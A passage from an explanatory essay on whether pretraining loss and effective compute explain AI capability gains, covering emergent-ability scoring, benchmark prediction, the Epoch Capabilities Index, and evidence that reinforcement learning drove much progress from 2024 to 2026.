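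Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two kinds of scoring. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model gave the right option the highest probability. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, or used enough questions to detect very low success rates, the improvement was smooth. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough score.

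The jumps still matter because users care about whole answers, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. But someone who looks only at whole answers may miss years of steady improvement.

Harsh scoring may not explain every case. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same data. On some tests, including MMLU and school mathematics, scores stayed at chance level until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and smoother scoring did not remove the threshold. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same. This supports the third premise fairly well, at least for models pretrained on the same data and not trained further.

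### How well developers can predict scores

Predicting the score on a particular test is harder than predicting loss. On a multiple-choice question, a model might give the right option a probability of 40% and a wrong one 45%, and score nothing. If a better model gives them 42% and 41%, it gets full marks, though its loss on the right option has fallen by only 0.05. The score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which a general scaling law doesn't describe.

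Developers have had some success predicting benchmark scores in two steps. For Llama 3, Meta first predicted how much probability a model would give to the right answers on a set of school science questions, and then used older models to convert that probability into a score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the prediction extrapolated across four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low for the 405-billion-parameter model. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of the HumanEval programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute.

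The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also describes a failure of prediction. On a task that involved judging whether a past bet had been wise, larger models had done worse than smaller ones because they judged the decision by its outcome. GPT-4 reversed the trend and answered nearly every question correctly. The successful predictions all concerned tests that developers already had and tasks that smaller models could already do a little. Nobody has shown that loss alone can predict when a model will be able to do a new kind of task.

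### A common scale for ability

A test of the whole argument needs a measure of ability that covers many years. Single tests don't last long enough, because models soon solve nearly everything on them. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model $m$ has an ability $C_m$, each test $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and the expected score is

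$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A program searches for the values that best reproduce all known scores. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 should score 50% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. A model with an ability of 150 should score 88% and 50%. A model that took only the easy test and scored 88% therefore gets the same index, 150, as one that took only the hard test and scored 50%. The index can compare models that have no test in common in this way, as long as other models link the tests.

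The index has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI set its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the example, ten points multiply the odds of a correct answer by 2.7, but there is no clear answer to whether ten points near the top represent as much ability as ten near the bottom. The index also measures only what its tests cover, largely mathematics, science and programming.

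Epoch AI found that the leading score rose faster from April 2024, and this faster rise continued into 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 the following March, a rate of about 15 points a year.

### What the argument leaves out

OpenAI's loss hardly moved during most of that time. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of its scores next to the losses:

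| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher on the index than GPT-4o, but its loss was only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than either, yet scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, which hardly changes the loss. The argument that effective compute improves ability by lowering the loss does not include this way of improving ability.

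Epoch AI cautions that several things changed within a few months in 2024: developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out long reasoning, and answers took more compute. The timing of the speed-up cannot show how much each change contributed, but it can give some evidence of whether they were part of the same shift. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the 2024 speed-up was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores also began to rise about twice as fast, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, each company's scores began to rise faster when it adopted a new method, while compute was growing across the whole industry.

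Ivanov offers the most direct estimate of how much pretraining still contributed. The study predicts the index scores of its 19 open-weight reasoning models from the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace (52%, range 35% to 75%) didn't require a lower loss. The other half was associated with better pretraining.

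The models date from January 2025 to July 2026, so this split doesn't cover the decade before, when post-training played a smaller part. Ivanov also doubts whether the split applies to closed models. The two halves are not independent, since reinforcement learning only works if the pretrained model already solves some of the problems.

In 2026 the pattern reversed. OpenAI's loss fell several times faster, yet neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a matching change. METR's researchers suggested an explanation on 5 December 2026, in a note that had received less review than their usual reports. Loss measures how well a model predicts a single token. Tests let a model write thousands, and models differ in how well they use those tokens. In Techkoll's summary of the researchers' idea, the balance between these two skills in OpenAI's models has changed over time, so progress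 could come mainly from one and then from the other at much the same overall pace. This explanation fits the table above, but it could also fit many other patterns, and METR has no separate measure of how well a model uses its tokens.

One could repair the argument by measuring efficiency with the index instead of the loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues do this and estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the older estimate from losses. The new figure is higher at least partly because it covers finished models, including their gains from post-training and longer reasoning. With training compute growing 4.4-fold a year, the new estimate raises algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute from 41% to 55%.

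But the sixfold figure does not fit the argument as it stands, because much of the progress it counts leaves the loss unchanged, which would make the second premise false. Dropping loss from the argument would avoid this, but "effective compute" would then include whatever made models more capable, and the claim that it explains their abilities would be partly true by definition. The version based on loss, by contrast, could have turned out wrong. It holds up well for the years up to GPT-4, but it does not explain a large part of the gains from 2024 on.
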